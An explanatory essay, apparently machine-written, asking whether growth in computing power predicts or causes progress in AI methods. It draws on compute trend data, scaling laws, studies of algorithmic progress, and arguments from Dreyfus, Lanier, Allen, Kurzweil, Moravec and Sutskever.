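# Does growth in computing power tell us how AI methods will advance?

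## What is growing, and what counts as progress in methods

Computing power has grown exponentially for more than sixty years, and many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend that growth to estimate when machines will reach some level of ability. A long-standing objection is that this trend describes only hardware. Computers also need programs, and the speed or price of a processor does not determine when somebody will think of a better program. Some reply that better hardware leads to better programs. Others reply that programs improve along their own trend, which forecasters can also extend. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "growth in computing power" and "better" can each mean several things.

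### Transistors, prices and training runs

The oldest of the curves counts transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point gave the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest. The number doubled every year along the line, which Moore extended to 1975 to predict 65,000 components. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which people now call Moore's law. It is a pattern observed in one industry rather than a law of physics, and it concerns how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost.

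Many people read Moore's law as a claim about speed. That reading did little harm for about thirty years, since clock speeds rose from a few megahertz in the 1970s to several gigahertz in the early 2000s. *Moore's Law is not Dead*, by the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, explains that most performance gains since then have come from chip design and from splitting work across many units that run in parallel. The manufacturing process alone now adds rather little speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade* reports that chips made with the process TSMC plans for 2028 will be only 1.83 times as fast, at the same power, as those made with its 2018 process.

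Buyers care more about operations per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Since 2023, this measure has risen by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, chip performance has grown faster than the transistor counts Moore's law predicts. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, whereas doubling every two years for nine years would multiply the number of transistors by about 23. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and the performance per dollar that buyers get in practice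 can differ considerably.

Most recent forecasts of AI rest on another quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make one model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same growth rate for leading language models since 2020.

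Training compute grows fivefold a year, far faster than chips improve, mostly because developers are spending more. They get more compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have climbed about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in operations per dollar, that gives 5.2-fold growth, close to what Epoch AI observes, though the match is only rough because the rates cover different years. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the total. Longer training runs add compute without better chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that longer runs supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018.

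Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) divides this growth into a part from hardware and a part from higher spending and more parallel chips. Hardware performance that doubles every two years grows eightfold in six years. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from decisions to buy more chips and use them together.

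The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the leading training runs. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock, as opposed to new sales, grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than both rates, partly because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on world production once that share is large. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power may therefore be extending a trend in chip manufacturing, in prices or in how much investors will pay,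 and these trends may not move together.

### Methods, and a way to measure them

Methods are the algorithms, model designs, training recipes and ways of handling data that turn compute into abilities. The changes of method that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) count in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* range from a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) to a new way of dividing a budget between a larger model and more training text. The best-known change in language modelling is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another at once.

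Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods. Many estimates of it also include better data, so a newsletter essay from Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress". GPT-5 is a recent example. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still does better on a range of tests, including a set of PhD-level science questions, so something other than the amount of training compute had improved.

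To say how much it improved, one has to know what extra compute buys by itself. That is the job of a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, its size or its data. For a modern Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the results of small-scale experiments with

L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is training compute in operations and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. No model can get a loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. Using ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 19%, and halving that part takes about 1,700 times the compute. The formula gives the return on more compute for one method that stays the same, and it has no term for the discovery of a better method.

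Researchers can use such a curve to express an improvement in method as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain. They compare the scores of two models with the same training compute C, one with the new technique and one without it. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old approach would have reached the new technique's higher score. The gain is C′/C. Other researchers hold the score fixed and ask how much less compute the new method needs to reach it.

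Suppose an old method needs 10^24 operations to reach some score and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^23. The gain is the ratio of the two, which is 4. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^24 operations with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24.

That last step assumes that the gain is the same at a higher score. The gain of 4 came from a score that the old method reaches with 10^24 operations, but the figure for effective compute concerns a score that the old method would reach only with 4 × 10^24. Gundlach and colleagues make this explicit by treating the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old one with C. The example establishes that f(10^24) = 4, but the effective-compute figure also requires f(4 × 10^24) = 4. This does not hold for what researchers call scale-dependent methods,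 because their gain grows with the compute used.

Estimates of effective compute also share any weaknesses of the task used to measure progress in methods. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold saving from better methods and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. The figure is their estimate of how much more compute developers would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018 by enlarging the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. But the 25-fold saving came from a single image-recognition task, while the largest runs of 2018 included systems that played board games. Hernandez and Brown described this part of their paper as speculative.

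The gain from a method can vary greatly from task to task. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training an existing model further on examples of people following instructions. Davidson and colleagues put the gain in effective compute from this extra training at more than 3,900 times for following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language tests, and nothing on many more. The regulatory analysis *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accordingly treats effective compute as a relative quantity, which has a value only for a chosen measure of performance. Compute and methods are also complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns against projecting performance over many orders of magnitude from gains in only one of them. Effective compute is a fair summary of a modest improvement, such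 as a fourfold gain, but no experiment has come near a millionfold gain from methods alone.

### Cheaper tasks and new tasks

Compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute an old method needs to the compute a new method needs for the same result, so it applies only if the old method can reach that result. Often it can, and progress then means doing a known task with less compute. Anyone with enough computers can check the ratio by training both models. But methods also make tasks possible for the first time, or, as Bengio and colleagues put it, enable "qualitatively new capabilities". If the old method stops improving before it reaches the required score, however much compute it uses, the gain is undefined.

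Hernandez and Brown ran into this problem with their own baseline. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which in 2012 recognised images better than any earlier system. Because AlexNet is the starting point, it counts as a gain of 1, although reaching that level was arguably the larger advance. In their example from games, enlarging DQN, an early game-playing method, until it matched AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For older programs that try every possibility, the ratio becomes too large to mean much. They conclude that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the savings they could observe. The reasoning is persuasive, but it remains a thought experiment because nobody has trained a DQN that large.

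It is also possible to overstate progress in methods. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher model with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation lets developers reproduce an existing result with less compute, but it doesn't help the builder of the largest model surpass that model.

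*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the usual calculation and also its reverse, estimating how much more capable models become at a fixed compute budget. The reverse calculation comes closer to recording novelty, because it counts scores that no earlier model with the same budget had reached. But it still needs a common scale of capability, which comes from tests that people have already written. The standard measure is therefore worst at recording the kind of progress that interests a forecaster who wants to know when a machine will first do something.

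### Implies, predicts, causes

The question whether growth in compute says anything about methods is really three questions.

More compute does not logically imply better methods. Chips could improve every year while everyone kept training the same design, and a scaling law describes exactly that situation. Growth in compute could still be evidence that methods will improve, because hardly any evidence about the future logically implies what it predicts, just as dark skies are evidence of rain but don't guarantee it.

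Another question is whether growth in compute statistically predicts better methods, which it could do without causing them. If rising investment pays for both chips and researchers, compute and methods will rise together, and a forecaster can estimate one from the other as long as the investment lasts. But any two things that rise steadily for a decade will correlate. Training compute has grown so regularly that it is hard to tell from the record whether methods improve with compute or merely with time, a doubt that Gundlach and colleagues raise about the existing estimates.

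The last question is whether growth in compute helps to cause better methods. It could, because laboratories test ideas by running experiments, and their research compute (the computing power they spend on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users) limits how many ideas they can try and at what size. Better methods can also lead to more compute, because better models bring in money. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of computing power at Anthropic and OpenAI to their rising revenue and funding.

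Someone who expects present trends to continue only needs to know whether growth in computing power predicts progress in methods. But to work out what would happen if the supply of chips stalled, or if governments restricted it, they need to know whether that growth causes the progress, because a correlation from the years of growth may mislead them badly. The answers may also depend on how computing power is measured, since transistor counts could be a poor guide to methods even if research compute is a good one.

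## The case that hardware growth tells us nothing about methods

The objection to forecasting AI from hardware is short enough to write out as premises and a conclusion.

1. A hardware curve gives the number of operations that a machine can run, or that a given sum of money will buy, at each date.
2. Somebody has to discover which operations to run, and that is separate work from building the machine.
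3. The number of operations available does not fix the date of that discovery.
4. So a hardware curve does not fix the date at which machines will first do something that needs an undiscovered method.

Hardly anyone disputes that chips and programs are separate inventions. The argument depends mostly on whether "fix" means that the hardware curve logically implies a date, helps to predict one, or helps to bring one about.

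The objection also depends on whether the task needs an undiscovered method. If a known method would do the job with more compute, we can predict the date from hardware growth. Chess programs once came close to this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes experiments from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson made versions of his chess program Belle play each other to isolate the effect of speed. Searching one level of moves deeper added about 200 points to a version's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, though the gain shrank above 2,000 points. A machine six times as fast could search about one level deeper. Anyone who knew these figures could have forecast chess ratings some years ahead from the price of chips, without assuming any new ideas, but the objection concerns tasks for which no such figures exist.

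### Dreyfus, Lanier and Wirth

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, attacked the habit of extrapolating from early success. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called this the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers commit it when they get a program to do a simple version of a task and then count every improvement as progress towards human intelligence. This assumes a continuous path from the simple version to the goal, but early progress doesn't show that such a path exists, just as getting higher up a hill doesn't show that a climber can reach the sky.

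The fallacy Dreyfus described in research on programs is to treat early success as a guarantee of eventual success. A forecaster who extends a hardware curve to the computing power of a brain makes the same assumption, because more operations help only if the programs that use them can eventually do what a brain does. But knowing about the fallacy doesn't help anyone tell in advance which methods will stall. Research on programs built from explicit rules did stall, as Dreyfus expected, while larger neural networks have gone much further than most researchers expected in 2012.

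Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, disputed the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. It was one of six beliefs he listed in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) as common among technologists. He accepted the hardware forecast, and thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he did not think software was keeping up, and he called this failure the "Great Shame of computer science".

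Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 the indexing took an hour. In 2000, on a laptop that was larger and faster in every respect, he had to leave it running overnight. One reason he gave was that the time an algorithm needs usually grows faster than the amount of data, and the data were growing too. He also said that disks had grown faster than the connections that read them, that large programs fill up with old code, and that programmers must reconcile pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. He thought Moore's law made matters worse because it pushes programmers to release new versions quickly, and the shortcuts they take make the next version harder to write. He saw no evidence that better hardware could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

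Programmers call the general pattern Wirth's law. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth wrote that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, and credited the observation to his colleague Martin Reiser. Around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory, and by 1995 editors took about a hundred times as much.

These observations apply poorly to AI. Wirth and Lanier were describing everyday software, whose makers have little reason to save operations when the customer's next computer will be faster anyway. AI laboratories pay for their own computing, and Hernandez and Brown found that training for image recognition came to need less of it over time, the opposite of the trend in Wirth's law. A slower program also doesn't necessarily use a worse method. Lanier's newer laptop could hold far more files, so the program may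 have had more to do. He admitted he was being a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved.

Lanier was sceptical of colleagues who imagined that, thanks to Moore's law, a neural network might grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He replied that in every known example, whatever can change quickly cannot change very much. This passage is less convincing now that programmers routinely ask large neural networks to write software. But faster chips alone did not produce those networks, because people also had to invent the Transformer and much else.

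### Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil's reply

In an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves raised the objection against a forecast by the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had argued from what he calls the law of accelerating returns that by 2045 machines would bring about a "singularity", a break in history beyond which nobody can see.

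*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by AI Impacts, summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because it would require science to speed up enormously.

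Allen and Greaves expected science to do the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution has refined each structure and circuit in the brain individually. They conclude that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on Arnold Kling's website. Even a full map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not let a programmer simulate the bird's flight without knowing how the parts work together.

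Allen and Greaves gave a reason to expect the discovery to come late. This goes further than the argument that hardware growth doesn't determine when the discovery will come, which gives no reason to expect it early or late.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. Kurzweil had written the book to answer such critics, including those who said that hardware was growing exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud". He also cited a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, who wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had.

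Kurzweil answered the complexity brake with an argument from the size of the genome, which he had already used against Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Without its repetitions, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil estimated that a record of the brain's connections would take a million times as much. The genome therefore cannot describe every circuit separately. It must specify processes that organise wiring that starts out partly random, and anyone who wanted to build a brain would need to learn those processes, not every circuit.

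The genome argument works well against the claim that each circuit has its own separate design. But we can't use it to predict when anyone will find the design, because a short description can take a very long time to find. For example, Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but nobody knew it for most of history.

Kurzweil also concedes more than the tone of his reply suggests. In a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*, he agreed that the software was the more controversial part of his forecast, and that without it a computer as powerful as a brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator". He based his software forecast on a separate curve from hardware, for knowledge of the brain, which he said was also growing exponentially. His disagreement with Allen is therefore about neuroscience, where Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate and Allen expects it to slow.

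AI has since advanced mostly through attempts to build it from scratch, such as the large language models of the 2020s, which owe little to a detailed understanding of the brain. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience and still have done little to slow AI.

### What no amount of hardware can replace

A simple calculation illustrates the claim that better methods matter more than better chips. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's efficiency by how the number of steps it takes grows with n, the size of the problem. Suppose a machine can run 10^12 steps in the time available, and the only known method takes 2^n steps, as it would if it tried every combination of n yes-or-no choices. Since 2^40 is about 10^12, the machine can handle problems up to about n = 40.

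A machine a million times as fast runs 10^18 operations in the same time, and since 2^60 is about 10^18, it reaches only about n = 60. Each doubling of hardware speed adds one to n. If somebody then found a method that takes n^2 steps, the original machine could reach n = 1,000,000, because a million squared is 10^12. The old method would need almost a million more doublings to get there, or about two million years at one doubling every two years.

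Such discoveries do happen. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of building an optimal binary search tree, an arrangement of sorted entries that makes the average search as short as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose steps grow as n^3, where n is the number of entries, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one whose steps grow as n log n. Ignoring constant factors, 10^12 operations are enough for Knuth's method to handle about 10,000 entries and for Hu and Tucker's to handle nearly 30 billion.

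The arithmetic supports the objection because it starts from a very inefficient method. If the known method already takes n^2 steps, a million times more hardware multiplies the reachable n by 1,000, and buying computers looks sensible. Training a language model falls between these cases. On the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, halving the avoidable part of the error takes about 1,700 times the compute. That is a lot of compute for the improvement, but developers would have it in less than five years if their compute grew fivefold a year.

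The arithmetic shows that no affordable amount of hardware could have replaced Hu and Tucker's idea, but it doesn't explain why the idea came in 1971 rather than 1951 or 1991. That explanation has to come from the historical record.

### How algorithms improved while hardware grew

Sherry and Thompson assembled the largest such record. The president's advisers whom Kurzweil cited had relied on progress in linear solvers, which are programs for one kind of planning problem. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether that case was typical. They went through 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, roughly one for each area and decade since the 1960s, and listed the problems the textbooks' authors considered important. This gave them 113 "families", each made up of all the algorithms for one problem. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for the dates when someone reduced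 the number of steps needed in the worst case.

They calculated the speed-up from each discovery by dividing the number of steps in the old algorithm by the number in the new one at a chosen problem size, then averaged the gain over the years. They compared the result with the growth of SPECint, a standard test of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. Hardware growth was the same for all the families, but their rates of improvement differed widely. Just under half improved little or not at all. At the other end, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because somebody had replaced an exponential method with one like those of Knuth or Hu and Tucker.

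The typical rate depends heavily on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm saves proportionally more on a larger one:

| Problem size (n) | Yearly improvement of the median family | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. The president's advisers were therefore right about a minority of the problems that Sherry and Thompson examined.

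The timing of the discoveries fits the objection even better, because hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n^3 steps. Within two years he had reduced this to n^2, and Michael Shamos had reduced it to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes n steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps than the method of five years earlier. Nobody can improve on Kadane's method by more than a constant factor, because any method has to read the whole list. Processors kept getting faster for decades afterwards, but this had no effect on the number of steps.

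Across all the algorithm families, progress slowed while hardware grew. In the 1970s researchers founded 23 new families and improved 34% of those they already had. Both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that researchers had already made the easy discoveries, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

That last possibility limits how much a forecaster of AI can learn from the study. Sherry and Thompson counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer to a precisely defined problem. They left out approximate methods, but most AI tasks, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence, have no provably correct answer. They also left out techniques that spread the same work over many processors, which have mattered a great deal in AI.

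Grace looked at fields closer to AI and found less support for the objection. She collected records of progress in six areas: logical satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Where she could, she estimated how much of the progress came from hardware and credited the rest to algorithms. In those areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

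The cleanest evidence came from contests in satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. The organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, so any gain on a repeated problem had to come from the programs. The time the best programs needed fell by 13% a year between those two contests. It fell by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, but the organisers also changed the machines slightly in that period.

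Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with roughly half of the gain due to hardware, according to noisy estimates. Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year over three decades, and about half of that also came from hardware. For factoring, Grace could not separate the contribution of hardware from that of better algorithms. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold.

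These records would count against the objection if it meant that progress in methods is too erratic to forecast. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and to form fairly smooth curves over a few years. A forecaster who assumed in 1990 that chess programs would keep gaining 50 points a year would have done well. Grace warned, however, that researchers and journalists tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, so readers should treat many of the figures as optimistic. Her survey also ended in 2013, before most of the work on modern neural networks.

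One study found jumps and the other found smooth curves, and much of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Sherry and Thompson followed single problems, where one idea can produce a large jump. A chess program combines dozens of techniques, and its rating averages over all of them. The satisfiability contests show both patterns. The average solving time fell moderately, but on individual problems the two-year reduction was spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%, and a few problems took longer than before.

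Training a large AI model is more like playing chess than sorting a list because the result depends on many techniques at once, which gives some reason to expect AI methods to improve smoothly. But progress stays smooth only while it consists of many small improvements, and a single discovery as large as Hu and Tucker's would cause a sudden jump.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

The current version of the objection comes from Ilya Sutskever, who did much to make AI models larger. He helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they scaled up one recipe. Companies considered that recipe a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better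 model. But the data are finite, and Sutskever did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever thinks the missing discovery concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. Models need far more examples than people do, and a model that excels in programming contests can still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. He takes people's skill at mathematics and programming as evidence of some better principle of learning, since evolution had no time to prepare them for either. More computation alone will not reveal that principle.

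Sutskever told Patel that computing power did limit research in the 1990s, when some researchers had good ideas but could test them only on computers too small to produce convincing results. He thinks that limit has largely gone. His team built AlexNet with two graphics processors, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the Transformer used more than 64, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's.

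Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. So it may take little compute to come up with an idea but a lot to learn which of fifty ideas will work at full size. Sutskever also has a stake in the question, because his company had raised $3 billion, whereas Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI and similar companies spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their computing power over many products and projects.

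AI systems became much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks during 2026. This is consistent with Sutskever's view, because he had already clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase remains untested. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes almost three years to grow a hundredfold, so the test would come around the end of 2028. The result would be hard to interpret, because laboratories change their methods as they scale. If the models of 2028 learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever could credit the discovery of the missing principle, while his critics could credit scale alone. Settling the question would require a laboratory to scale up an unchanged method a hundredfold, which no laboratory has a commercial reason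 to do.

### How far the argument reaches

The objection succeeds as a point of logic. The method for solving the maximum subarray problem, for example, has not improved since 1982, although chips have. Anyone who argues that computers will match the brain's abilities by a certain year because they will match its speed by then needs another premise. Kurzweil recognised this when he added his curve for neuroscience.

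The argument that hardware growth tells us nothing about methods is much weaker than the argument that it does not imply they will advance. Hardware trends can rule out some dates for an advance even if they can't be used to predict the exact one. If a method needs 10^24 operations to produce anything useful, nobody will see it work until someone can run that many. Forecasters can therefore use the trend to work out the earliest date for an advance, but only if they can roughly estimate how much compute the task will require with a method they haven't seen.

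The historical record also cannot rule out a causal link. Sherry and Thompson's families improved at very different rates under the same hardware growth, so hardware does not explain why one family did better than another. But it could still have raised the average rate of improvement across all of them. Faster machines let people attempt larger problems, where a better algorithm helps more, and that might encourage people to look for one. A researcher would have to test this by comparing fields whose computing power grew at different rates, or by following one field through a change in its supply of computing power, because hardware growth was the same for every family in the record.

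In at least one important case, hardware caused the delay. AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, against roughly 25% for its rivals. In an email that Grace reprints, Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, wrote that the winners had used "my good old convolutional net". He credited their success to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which let them train a model in about a week on one machine and spend months trying variations. Somebody in 1990 who believed in convolutional networks could have learned a good deal about when they would succeed by watching the price of computation, but Kadane could have learned nothing about his list of numbers that way.

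## The case that better hardware brings better methods

Kadane could have found his method with pencil and paper, but LeCun's networks depended on faster machines. People who expect better hardware to bring better methods think that most of AI is like LeCun's networks in this respect. They expect the pattern to hold in practice, though it isn't logically necessary.

### Moravec and raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a student of AI founder John McCarthy, blamed the field's disappointing results on weak computers. He compared his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, with human vision. The eye delivers about ten images a second of a million points each, and Moravec assumed that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, on every image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 would have needed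 160 seconds for just one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. His separate estimate for the whole brain, which assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, also showed that computers were about a million times too slow. He expected affordable machines to close the gap in about ten years.

Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines had to get the wings almost perfect, but a strong engine lets even a bad aeroplane fly, and its builders can then improve it by experience. He thought that researchers with weak computers were wasting effort searching for methods that needed little computing power, which might not exist. With more power, they could start with methods that need a lot of computation, compare them by experiment and refine the best.

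McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". An unsigned file from McCarthy's computer directory, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), contains a test of Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could perform all thousand operations on a single image in 160,000 seconds (just under two days). Anyone who had a brute-force method for vision should therefore have been able to show it working on one photograph.

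The test is a good reply to the claim that the methods already existed. It is a weaker reply to the claim that more computing power would help people find them, because a researcher who waits two days for each image can't try many programs. The commenter also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives historical evidence that better hardware brings better methods. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but individual AI programs ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. Research groups had multiplied and money was short, so as prices fell they bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs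 began to read text, recognise speech and drive robots across country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. Chess programs had improved all along, and the prestige of chess had persuaded IBM, Cray and others to lend their best machines.

Moravec's record is cruder than Sherry and Thompson's, but computing power did differ between the fields he covers. In most of them it changed suddenly around 1990, and progress changed with it.

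The economist Robin Hanson suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought computing power limited those fields. They had chosen problems that they believed depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect progress on those problems to track hardware. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computation and enormous knowledge. Large language models have since done well on many of the knowledge-heavy problems after training that used enormous amounts of computation, which favours Moravec's view. But they also needed a vast supply of text, which faster chips did not provide.

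### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec wrote about AI research, whereas Kurzweil proposed a law for technology in general. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people use the products of each stage of a technology to create the next, so progress speeds up. Engineers, for instance, design new computers with the help of existing ones. In its simplest form his model has two equations:

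V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

More knowledge of how to build computers (W) gives more computing power per dollar (V), modeled as V = c₁W. Better computers in turn add to knowledge faster, modeled as dW/dt = c₂V, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially and V grows with it. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth is faster still.

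Kurzweil compared the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Progress in each eventually levelled off, but by then engineers had found another.

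In this model, W is knowledge of how to build computers, so the equations don't cover software. Kurzweil extended the law to software because he thought programmers also use what they have made to make better products, and he expected better computers to speed up the brain research on which he based his software forecast.

In *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT* (2001), his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar would buy doubled about every year. At those rates, over thirty years processing power per dollar would grow about a billionfold and programmers' productivity only 32-fold. Productivity measures how fast a team can write a program, not how soon anyone will think of a new method.

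His example of progress was speech recognition. In 1985, a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a program with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 and could. This improvement combines faster processors with better methods, so it can't show how much one contributed to the other. The law gives a plausible reason for hardware and software to improve together, but it doesn't specify how strong the link is. That depends on how hardware affects research, which it could do in at least four ways.

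### Known methods become usable

Faster hardware leads to better methods most directly when it makes an existing method worth using. Neural networks are the standard example, and the dates here come from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each of a network's internal numbers after an error, dates from 1963, and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, date from 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after these ideas were in place.

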